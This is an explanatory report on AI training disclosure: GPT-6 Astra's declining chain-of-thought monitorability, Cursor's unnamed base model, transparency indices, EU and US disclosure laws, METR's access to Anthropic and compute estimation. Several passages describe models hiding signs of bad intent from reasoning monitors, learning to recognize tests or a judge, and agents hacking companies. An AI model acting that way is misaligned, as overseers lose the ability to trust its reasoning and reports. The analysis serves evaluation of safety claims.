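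The figure is useful but hard to check. Pachocki was comparing Astra with GPT-4, whose architecture OpenAI withheld in 2023, and Astra's depth is also undisclosed. Nor does his statement confirm the press report. Raschka points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit his statement, while Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence. Raschka considers it highly likely that Astra loops, but he thinks better training data and methods explain most of its performance.

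Raschka also doubts that looping caused much of the decline in monitorability. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it writes less. He notes that of two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, but he doesn't think anyone is seriously worried that Sol is much less interpretable.

In the closest experiment he describes, researchers gave a one-billion-parameter model a related kind of internal feedback, and its reasoning on mathematics problems became shorter without losing accuracy. The effect disappeared after they trained the model to follow instructions. They did not test whether adding ordinary layers would also shorten the reasoning, and they did not establish whether the shorter reasoning was a less faithful record.

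OpenAI has since published more about the causes. Three days after the launch, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that developers could rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring. A larger OpenAI study, which Pachocki co-wrote, followed on November 10. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines pre-training, architecture, reinforcement learning and data generated by other models. It measures monitorability indirectly, by how well a model solves problems without writing down any reasoning and how well it can control what it writes.

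Models that predicted text better after pre-training were also better at reasoning without writing it out, as were models with some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

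The study supports Pachocki's claim that monitoring would become harder even without new architectures. It also supports part of the critics' case, because some architectural changes let a model reason more without writing. It weakens Raschka's comparison of Luna and Sol. If better models generally need less written reasoning, Sol may well be harder to monitor than Luna, though few people worried about it.

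The right response to the test result depends on its cause. If looping explained most of Astra's decline, OpenAI could go back to an ordinary architecture and other companies could agree not to use loops. If the main causes are better pre-training and more reinforcement learning, a ban on looping would achieve much less, and developers would need other ways to detect misbehaviour. The published evidence favours the second explanation, but it does not show how much each factor contributed to Astra's decline.

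Developers have known for some time that such training details matter. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including Pachocki, 2025) recommended that developers consider how their development decisions affect monitoring. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), the paper also asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and under the European Union's code of practice this report is filed with the EU's AI Office.

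### Composer 2 and its base model

A company can also leave out which model it started from. When Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, it published a chart of scores and costs on CursorBench, a programming benchmark. *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, a post on a developer's personal site, puts Composer 2's score at about 61%, at the lowest cost of the models shown. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 58% at roughly five times Composer 2's cost, and GPT-5.4 scored about 63% at three times the cost.

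Cursor credited the result to its "first continued pretraining run" and the reinforcement learning that followed. It did not name the base model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, or include it in the comparison charts.

A developer known as Fynn discovered this within hours. VentureBeat reports that Fynn inspected the requests Cursor's software sent and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL". Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, soon confirmed the connection, and co-founder Aman Sanger said it had been a mistake not to disclose the base model.

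According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Robinson also said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training. If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had, and Fynn's word "just" was unfair.

But the split in compute doesn't show how much of Composer 2's ability came from Cursor's training, because the model may have learned most of its general knowledge and much of its programming in the first quarter of that compute. Measuring what Cursor added would require running Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 on the same tests with the same harness, and the launch charts left out Kimi K2.5. If Kimi K2.5 scored 50%, for example, Cursor's training added 11 points to reach Composer 2's 61%. If it scored 30%, the training added 31.

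The 61% still describes the product customers were buying, but knowing the base model mainly changes what readers can conclude about Cursor. A high score is evidence that Cursor can improve a strong model for programming, not that it can build one from scratch. Investors and governments counting the companies that can train a leading model would be wrong to include Cursor because of Composer 2.

A model's origin also affects a company's obligations to its supplier. Kimi K2.5's modified MIT licence allows commercial use, but a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the Kimi name. Whether Cursor had to do so depends on its revenue and on any separate agreement with Moonshot, but customers and competitors can't raise the question until they know which base model Cursor used.

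A security reviewer also needs the base model's name, because a fine-tuned model may keep weaknesses from its base. Published attacks on Kimi K2.5 are therefore worth trying on Composer 2. Some organizations also restrict models by country of origin. The reviewer should ask separately who runs the model, because using Moonshot's weights does not by itself send a customer's code to Moonshot. If the base model's developer hasn't disclosed its training data, the company that adapts the model can't fully rule out overlap with test data.

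Starting from an existing model most directly affects claims about cost. Cursor did not have to pay for the original pre-training of Kimi K2.5, which is one reason a smaller company could offer a competitive model cheaply. Comparing Cursor's training costs with those of a company that trained a model from scratch would repeat the mistake some readers made with DeepSeek's figures. The total cost of the capability includes Moonshot's spending as well as Cursor's.

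Later coverage made these checks easier. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article about the next version, Composer 2.5, opens by identifying Kimi K2.5 as the base and also lists the model's architecture. DeepSeek went further with some of its smaller models by putting their origin in their names. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for instance, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

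That name also shows that the model was distilled, and distillation raises the same questions even when a company trains its own model from scratch. Suppose a company trains a model on a million answers from a competitor's stronger model. The new model's scores may be accurate, but they partly reflect the competitor's work. The company's training bill excludes what the competitor spent to build the stronger model. The competitor's terms may also forbid training on its model's answers.

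Outsiders will usually find distillation harder to establish than a shared base. If two models' weights are public, outsiders can compare their layer sizes and parameters. Distillation leaves less direct evidence, such as similar phrasing or the same unusual mistakes, which can also come from training on the same web pages. Kahn reports that the US government and American companies have accused Chinese companies of campaigns to distill leading models. These accusations are hard to judge from benchmark scores, because many recipes could produce the same scores.

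Distillation can also matter for safety. OpenAI's November study found that training on model-generated data can give a model more control over its written reasoning. Astra was trained partly on output from older OpenAI models, so an auditor would want to know how much of that output contained written reasoning and how OpenAI had trained those models.

### Asking how else a good result could arise

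A report of a safety result should include any training details that could have produced the result even if the model lacks the claimed property. For Google's run, the claim would have been that the model cheated less, and the missing detail was the penalty on its written reasoning. Readers don't need the rest of the recipe, such as the learning rate or most of the data mix, to judge the claim.

The model card for Grok 4.20 is an example. In it, xAI (2026) writes that it penalized harmful tendencies during training, reducing the reward according to how severe a language model judged the bad behaviour to be. Some of the penalties came from environments designed to provoke the behaviour. xAI also reports how often the model lied on a modified version of MASK, a set of questions that tests honesty.

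A low rate of lying on MASK could mean that the model had become honest. It could also mean that it had learned to avoid statements the judge would call lies, or to recognize the kind of question used to provoke them. Readers would therefore want to know how closely the training environments resembled MASK and whether the judge could see the model's written reasoning.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose an honest model passes an honesty test 95% of the time and a dishonest one passes 20% of the time. For a reader who thinks the two are equally likely, a pass raises the probability that the model is honest to

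0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 83%.

Now suppose the developer trained the model with a judge that looks for the same signs as the test, and that a dishonest model with this training passes 80% of the time. The same pass then gives

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%.

The test has become almost useless, even though the score is the same. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out any benefit from the training. Penalizing lies probably makes some models more honest, so the reader should perhaps start above 50%. But that confidence would come from the training method, and the test would add little to it.

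The same reasoning suggests what to ask about other common results:

| Published result | How it could arise without the claimed property | Training fact to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Few signs of bad intent in written reasoning | The model learned not to write them | Whether any reward depended on the reasoning |
| High refusal rate under attack | The model practised on the same attacks | Whether the developer kept the test attacks out of training |
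| Good behaviour when tempted | The model learned to recognize such tests | Whether training included similar traps |
| Few lies on an honesty test | The model learned what the judge looks for | What the judge could see, and how similar the questions were |

Sometimes a training detail makes a result more convincing. OpenAI kept an automated attacker out of Astra's training, so practice can't explain Astra's refusal results against it. A worrying training detail also does not prove that a result is false. Google learned what its penalty had done by checking the model's solutions as well as its words. A developer that has trained on the signs of a behaviour can likewise measure the behaviour directly.

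## Training details left out of a release: the reasons, and other places to look

Release materials often omit the training details that would help explain a test result. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each for something a company could publish about its leading model. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image and video models, each scored 14.

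Some of the indicators concern subjects such as usage policies and whistleblower protection, so the scores by topic are more useful here:

| Topic | Average score | What companies published |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 40% | 12 of 13 gave test results, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests |
| Sources of the data | 31% | Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data |
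| Compute | 26% | Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gave the compute for the final training run |
| Properties of the data | 15% | Five gave the amount of data |

These averages understate the gap between capability disclosure and recipe disclosure. Only one of the four capability indicators covers test results, and every company except Midjourney earned that point. The other three lowered the capability average, because only seven companies listed the skills they targeted in post-training, two made their tests repeatable, and none adequately reported train-test overlap.

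In its answers, IBM estimated that its Granite 3 model with 8 billion parameters cost $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for finding good training settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run and $2 million for post-training. Disclosing only the cost of the final pre-training run would have left out four-fifths of the total.

Companies that release their weights do not always score well. DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also reports that none of 16 notable open releases came with the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

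The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but companies changed less than this suggests. Wan and colleagues made the index stricter, leaving only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, and scored a different group of companies. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025. The four newcomers averaged about 22.

Some companies disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave its training compute as 6 × 10²³ operations in 2024 but published no figure in 2025. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the share of companies that agreed to submit a report to the index fell from 74% to 30%. The December 2025 edition is still the latest on the index's website.

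### Reasons for withholding

Competition is the reason companies give most openly. Mistral writes on its help pages that keeping its training datasets and methods private "helps us protect our intellectual property and maintain model quality". The concern about intellectual property is credible, because competitors do use published recipes. AMD trained Instella-MoE partly on data from the OLMo 3 project. It is less clear how secrecy maintains quality, since publishing a list of datasets would not make an existing model worse, though it might help someone plant bad material in the sources of a future one.

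During the debate over the EU's rules, Open Future (2024), a European organization that campaigns for open data, replied that trade secrets should not be a "blanket justification" when the public has legitimate reasons to know about training data. A company would then have to defend each omission separately. A rival could save money by copying an exact data mix or reward formula, but would gain little from learning whether a company trains on its customers' conversations. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose a lot and still sell models. But IBM's small Granite models were not competing to be the most capable, so IBM may have had less to lose than OpenAI or Google.

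Companies also cite misuse and security, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. This reason is strongest for details that would help someone do harm. If a developer removed dangerous biology papers from its data, publishing their titles would show an attacker what to read. The reason is much weaker for the number of parameters or the share of text in each language. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google justify some omissions on security grounds, yet both companies earned the point for describing how they protect their weights from theft. If they can safely publish something about that, they can probably publish something about most other subjects. A developer can also show the dangerous details to a regulator or an outside evaluator without publishing them.

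Companies are unlikely to admit that they omit data sources to avoid copyright suits, so the evidence for this motive is indirect. Wan and colleagues suggest that current lawsuits discourage disclosure, and mention that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. Even a developer that believes its training was legal may stay silent, because the law is unsettled and a successful defence is expensive. But copyright holders cannot enforce their rights if they don't know who used their work, so companies' fear of being sued is also a reason for lawmakers to require disclosure.

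Some companies say contracts prevent them from naming their suppliers. Midjourney writes that its deals for private datasets are "bound by confidentiality obligations". That may be true, but Midjourney agreed to those terms, and it could ask for different ones in future deals.

The last reason is the work of documenting the details. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and seven declined to take part (01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia). One said its team was too busy, another that it did not consider itself an AI developer, and a third that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses. The paper does not identify which company gave which reason, but a busy team would be a poor excuse for Apple, Microsoft or Nvidia. The three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) sell mainly to businesses, which weakens the third reason.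 Documentation does take effort, though. Companies had four to six weeks to prepare a report, and measuring the energy used by a training run is harder than naming the crawler.

### What an omission shows

If a reader can't find a fact in a company's documents, the company may have kept it secret, never measured it, thought it unimportant, or published it somewhere else. The omission alone does not show that the company skipped a step or did anything improper. For example, if a model card doesn't mention removing duplicates from the training data, that is weak evidence that the company left them in.

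The index shows how easily readers can assume that a company doesn't do something because they can't find a document describing it. After Wan and colleagues sent the companies their first scores, the companies corrected or clarified an average of about 19 answers each, and scores rose by almost ten points on average. A reader who relied on the first search would have reported many omissions that the companies' replies resolved.

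Some omissions are more informative than others. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some problem, and that 90% of companies without the problem would say so, compared with 10% of companies that have it. If the company says nothing, the chance of a problem rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%.

If no company reports on the subject, silence is equally likely either way and the chance stays at 50%. Silence about train-test overlap is close to this case, because few companies report it. A company that published no capability results would stand out much more.

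An omission also deserves more attention when the company used to publish the fact, or when the fact is easy to state and important to customers. The second condition applied when Cursor did not name the base model of Composer 2. Even then, the sensible next step is to ask the company. An answer of "no" is a disclosure that readers can later hold the company to.

### Training summaries under EU law

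The EU's AI Act gives different readers different amounts of information about a model. Anyone can read a summary of its training content. Companies that build products on the model are also entitled to documentation of its architecture, its number of parameters, and the type and origin of its training data. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, can also ask for the training compute, training time and energy use. Developers of free, open-source models must publish the summary, but they do not have to prepare the other documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

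*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) notes that most documentation under the EU AI Act is confidential, so the public summary of training content is the main source for outsiders. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a developer must publish the summary on its website and wherever it distributes the model, by the day the model goes on the EU market. Developers can give less detail about licensed data than about other sources. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the form a "common minimal baseline", so developers can add more.

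The duty to publish summaries began on August 2, 2025, though models already on the market by that date have until August 2027. The power to enforce the duty began on August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. The deadline seems to have led developers to publish more summaries. Earlier in 2026, ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* reported that only four developers had published summaries, all for small or open-source models. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

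The same project, based at Trinity College Dublin, could not find summaries for 46 other models that it thinks need one. Four are from IBM and two from Writer, the two highest scorers in the transparency index. These companies may have put their summaries where the researchers did not look, or they may have been slow to follow a new rule. OpenAI has a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it may believe one document covers both. The project calls its list preliminary and asks readers to send it any summaries they find.

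Enforcement has only just started. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes the first formal requests, which the AI Office sent on August 24. The office is also checking whether developers have complied with the rules on summaries, according to the AI Accountability Lab. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked other companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. The investigation could give the regulator more information about the models, but the public may not see it.

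The EU is still working out the procedure for fines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would normally give the AI Office five years to fine a company. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years. Companies could see the case file only through outside advisers. The amendments to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mostly concerned high-risk AI systems and did not delay enforcement of the training summary requirement.

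### A detailed summary and a thin one

The official form has the same fields for every developer, so readers can compare two summaries line by line. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5, and Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers its image and video models.

| Field | Apertus 1.5 | Midjourney |
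|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | 17 trillion tokens | Less than 1 billion tokens |
| Number of images | 1 million to 1 billion | More than 1 billion |
| Large public datasets | 18 described, with their licences | None named |
| Languages | More than 1,000, with the datasets they came from | "both European and non-European languages" |
| Commercially licensed data | None | Yes, without names |
| Data from users | None | Yes, from interactions with the models |
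| Respect for website opt-outs | Describes the method and the date of the opt-out list | Followed robots.txt files "where appropriate" |
| Latest data | April 28, 2026, for pre-training | March 2026 |
| AI Accountability Lab's grades | B+ for transparency, A+ for usefulness | D for transparency, D+ for usefulness |

Midjourney's least useful answers are about its web crawling. In the field for the crawler's name, it wrote "Deals are bound by confidentiality obligations", which seems to answer a different question. Without the name, website owners can't search for the crawler in their server logs or block it specifically. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, says developers must also list the websites that supplied the most data. Midjourney gave ".com, .org, and .net as well as other global sites", which covers almost every website.

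Some of Midjourney's figures are also hard to reconcile. It reports more than 1 billion images and less than 1 billion tokens of text, which it describes as annotations and captions. Even a one-word caption for every image would exceed 1 billion tokens. Midjourney doesn't explain this in its summary. Perhaps most of the images have no captions, or it counted the captions as part of the image data.

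The Apertus summary is more detailed, so critics can find more in it to question. The institute writes that it excluded data with "sharealike" licences, which require anyone who adapts the material to share the result on the same terms. But it lists one of its speech datasets, People's Speech, under a mixture of licences that includes a sharealike one. For two other mixed datasets, it says it used only the parts that complied with its policy. It doesn't say this for People's Speech, so a reader can ask whether it excluded the sharealike data there too.

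The opt-out method has a limit too. The institute removed pages from websites that were blocking common AI crawlers in January 2025, going back through all its web data to 2013. A publisher that first blocked crawlers in 2026 would apparently not be covered, so its older pages could still be in the data. Midjourney's summary doesn't describe its method in enough detail for anyone to find such a gap.

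The comparison is somewhat unfair to Midjourney, because a public research project that uses open data has fewer commercial secrets and no licensing deals to protect. But secrecy about suppliers doesn't explain why a company would leave out the public datasets. Midjourney is also less unusual than it looks in the table. The AI Accountability Lab gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 better grades for transparency, C+ and C, but the same D+ as Midjourney for usefulness.

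### California and New York

California's AB 2013 is the American law closest to the EU's rule on summaries. Developers who offer generative AI to Californians must post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover twelve points, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether it used synthetic data. The law specifies no penalties, so enforcement probably depends on California's general law against unfair business practices.

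xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that AB 2013 would force it to reveal trade secrets and violate its freedom of speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The judge accepted that information about datasets could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not shown that its own datasets or methods were unusual. That is close to Open Future's argument that a company should have to explain what a particular disclosure would cost it.

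California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are mainly about catastrophic risks. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe the kind of information removed and why. RAISE also requires large developers to publish a safety framework.

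Neither law requires a company to publish its data mix, number of parameters or exact training compute, so readers will find little about the training recipe in these documents. They can still use them to check safety claims in a system card.

| Law | What the public sees | What authorities also receive | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | Technical documentation, including compute, on request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
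| California AB 2013 | Summary of datasets | Nothing further | None in the law itself | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework and a report with each new frontier model | Reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

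### Evaluators with inside access

Outside evaluators sometimes see evidence that a company keeps private. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, worked at Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge.

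METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One piece of evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

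When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Information about how each company prepared its models for the tests would help to decide between these explanations.

Readers can check very little of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told them that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason could be commercial, safety-related or both, because faster progress at other companies might draw customers away from Anthropic and leave everyone less time to prepare for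 more capable systems.

Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which they usually don't when a company leaves something out of a system card.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described a considerable but less than twofold speed-up from AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

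The public wording may well have been accurate, but "roughly 2" would have been more informative. The difference matters because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says those models may already have crossed the threshold. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed how much uncertainty the public one left out.

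This kind of access is only a partial substitute for publication. Anthropic chose to give METR access and kept the right to redact non-public information. The assessment was about the speed of research, so readers cannot learn from it which data went into any particular Claude model. Evaluators also may not judge whether the secrecy is justified. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), about a report from February, notes that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence and that METR had not reviewed whether omitting that evidence was appropriate.

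### Estimating size and compute from outside

If neither the company nor an evaluator publishes a model's size or compute, outsiders can try to estimate them. The most direct method is the hardware calculation used above to check Trinity Large, but the only public input for GPT-6 Astra is the reported chip count of more than 100,000.

A reader can fill in the rest with assumptions. Suppose each chip has a peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second, like the B300, and achieves between 10% and 35% of it, the range for the three training runs compared earlier. If Astra's run lasted between 30 and 120 days, the lowest and highest estimates are

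10⁵ × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.10 × (2.6 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

10⁵ × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.35 × (1.04 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The highest estimate is 14 times the lowest, even though both start with the same number of chips. The true figure could lie outside the range if OpenAI used different chips or a lower-precision format, or trained for a shorter or longer time.

Estimating the number of parameters from compute adds more uncertainty. In the rule *C* ≈ 6*ND*, the number of parameters (*N*) and the number of training tokens (*D*) are both unknown, and OpenAI's EU summary gives only a lower limit for the amount of text, 10 trillion tokens. If Astra trained on all of that text at least once, it has at most about 1 trillion active parameters under the low compute estimate and about 14 trillion under the high one, a range too wide to be useful to most readers.

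Another method uses the speed at which a model generates text to set an upper limit on its number of active parameters. To produce a token, the chips normally have to read every active parameter from memory. Eight chips that each read 8 trillion bytes per second can read 64 trillion bytes per second together. If a model on those chips generates 100 tokens per second, the chips can read at most 640 billion bytes for each token, so the model has at most 640 billion active parameters at one byte each. But outsiders rarely know the details that determine this limit. It doubles if the company uses 16 chips, doubles again if each parameter is stored in half a byte, and rises further if the software produces several tokens at a time.

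Researchers can also estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. They measure how scores rise with compute among models whose compute is known, then find the compute that would match the new model's score. The estimate will be too high if the new model had more training for the test or a better recipe than those models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU than older ones at equal compute. If scores rose by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, a researcher who ignored that difference would overestimate a newer model's compute by a factor of 10^0.7, or about five.

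The errors are probably largest for the models that readers care about most. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose the least about the models with the highest compute, as estimated by Epoch AI. Researchers must therefore test their methods mainly on smaller or more open models and assume that the largest ones follow the same pattern.

A rough estimate is enough to conclude that Astra is almost certainly over the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Even at the lowest speed assumed above, 100,000 chips would pass that threshold in about five days. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations falls inside the estimated range, so readers cannot tell from the number of chips alone whether Astra's training run passed it.
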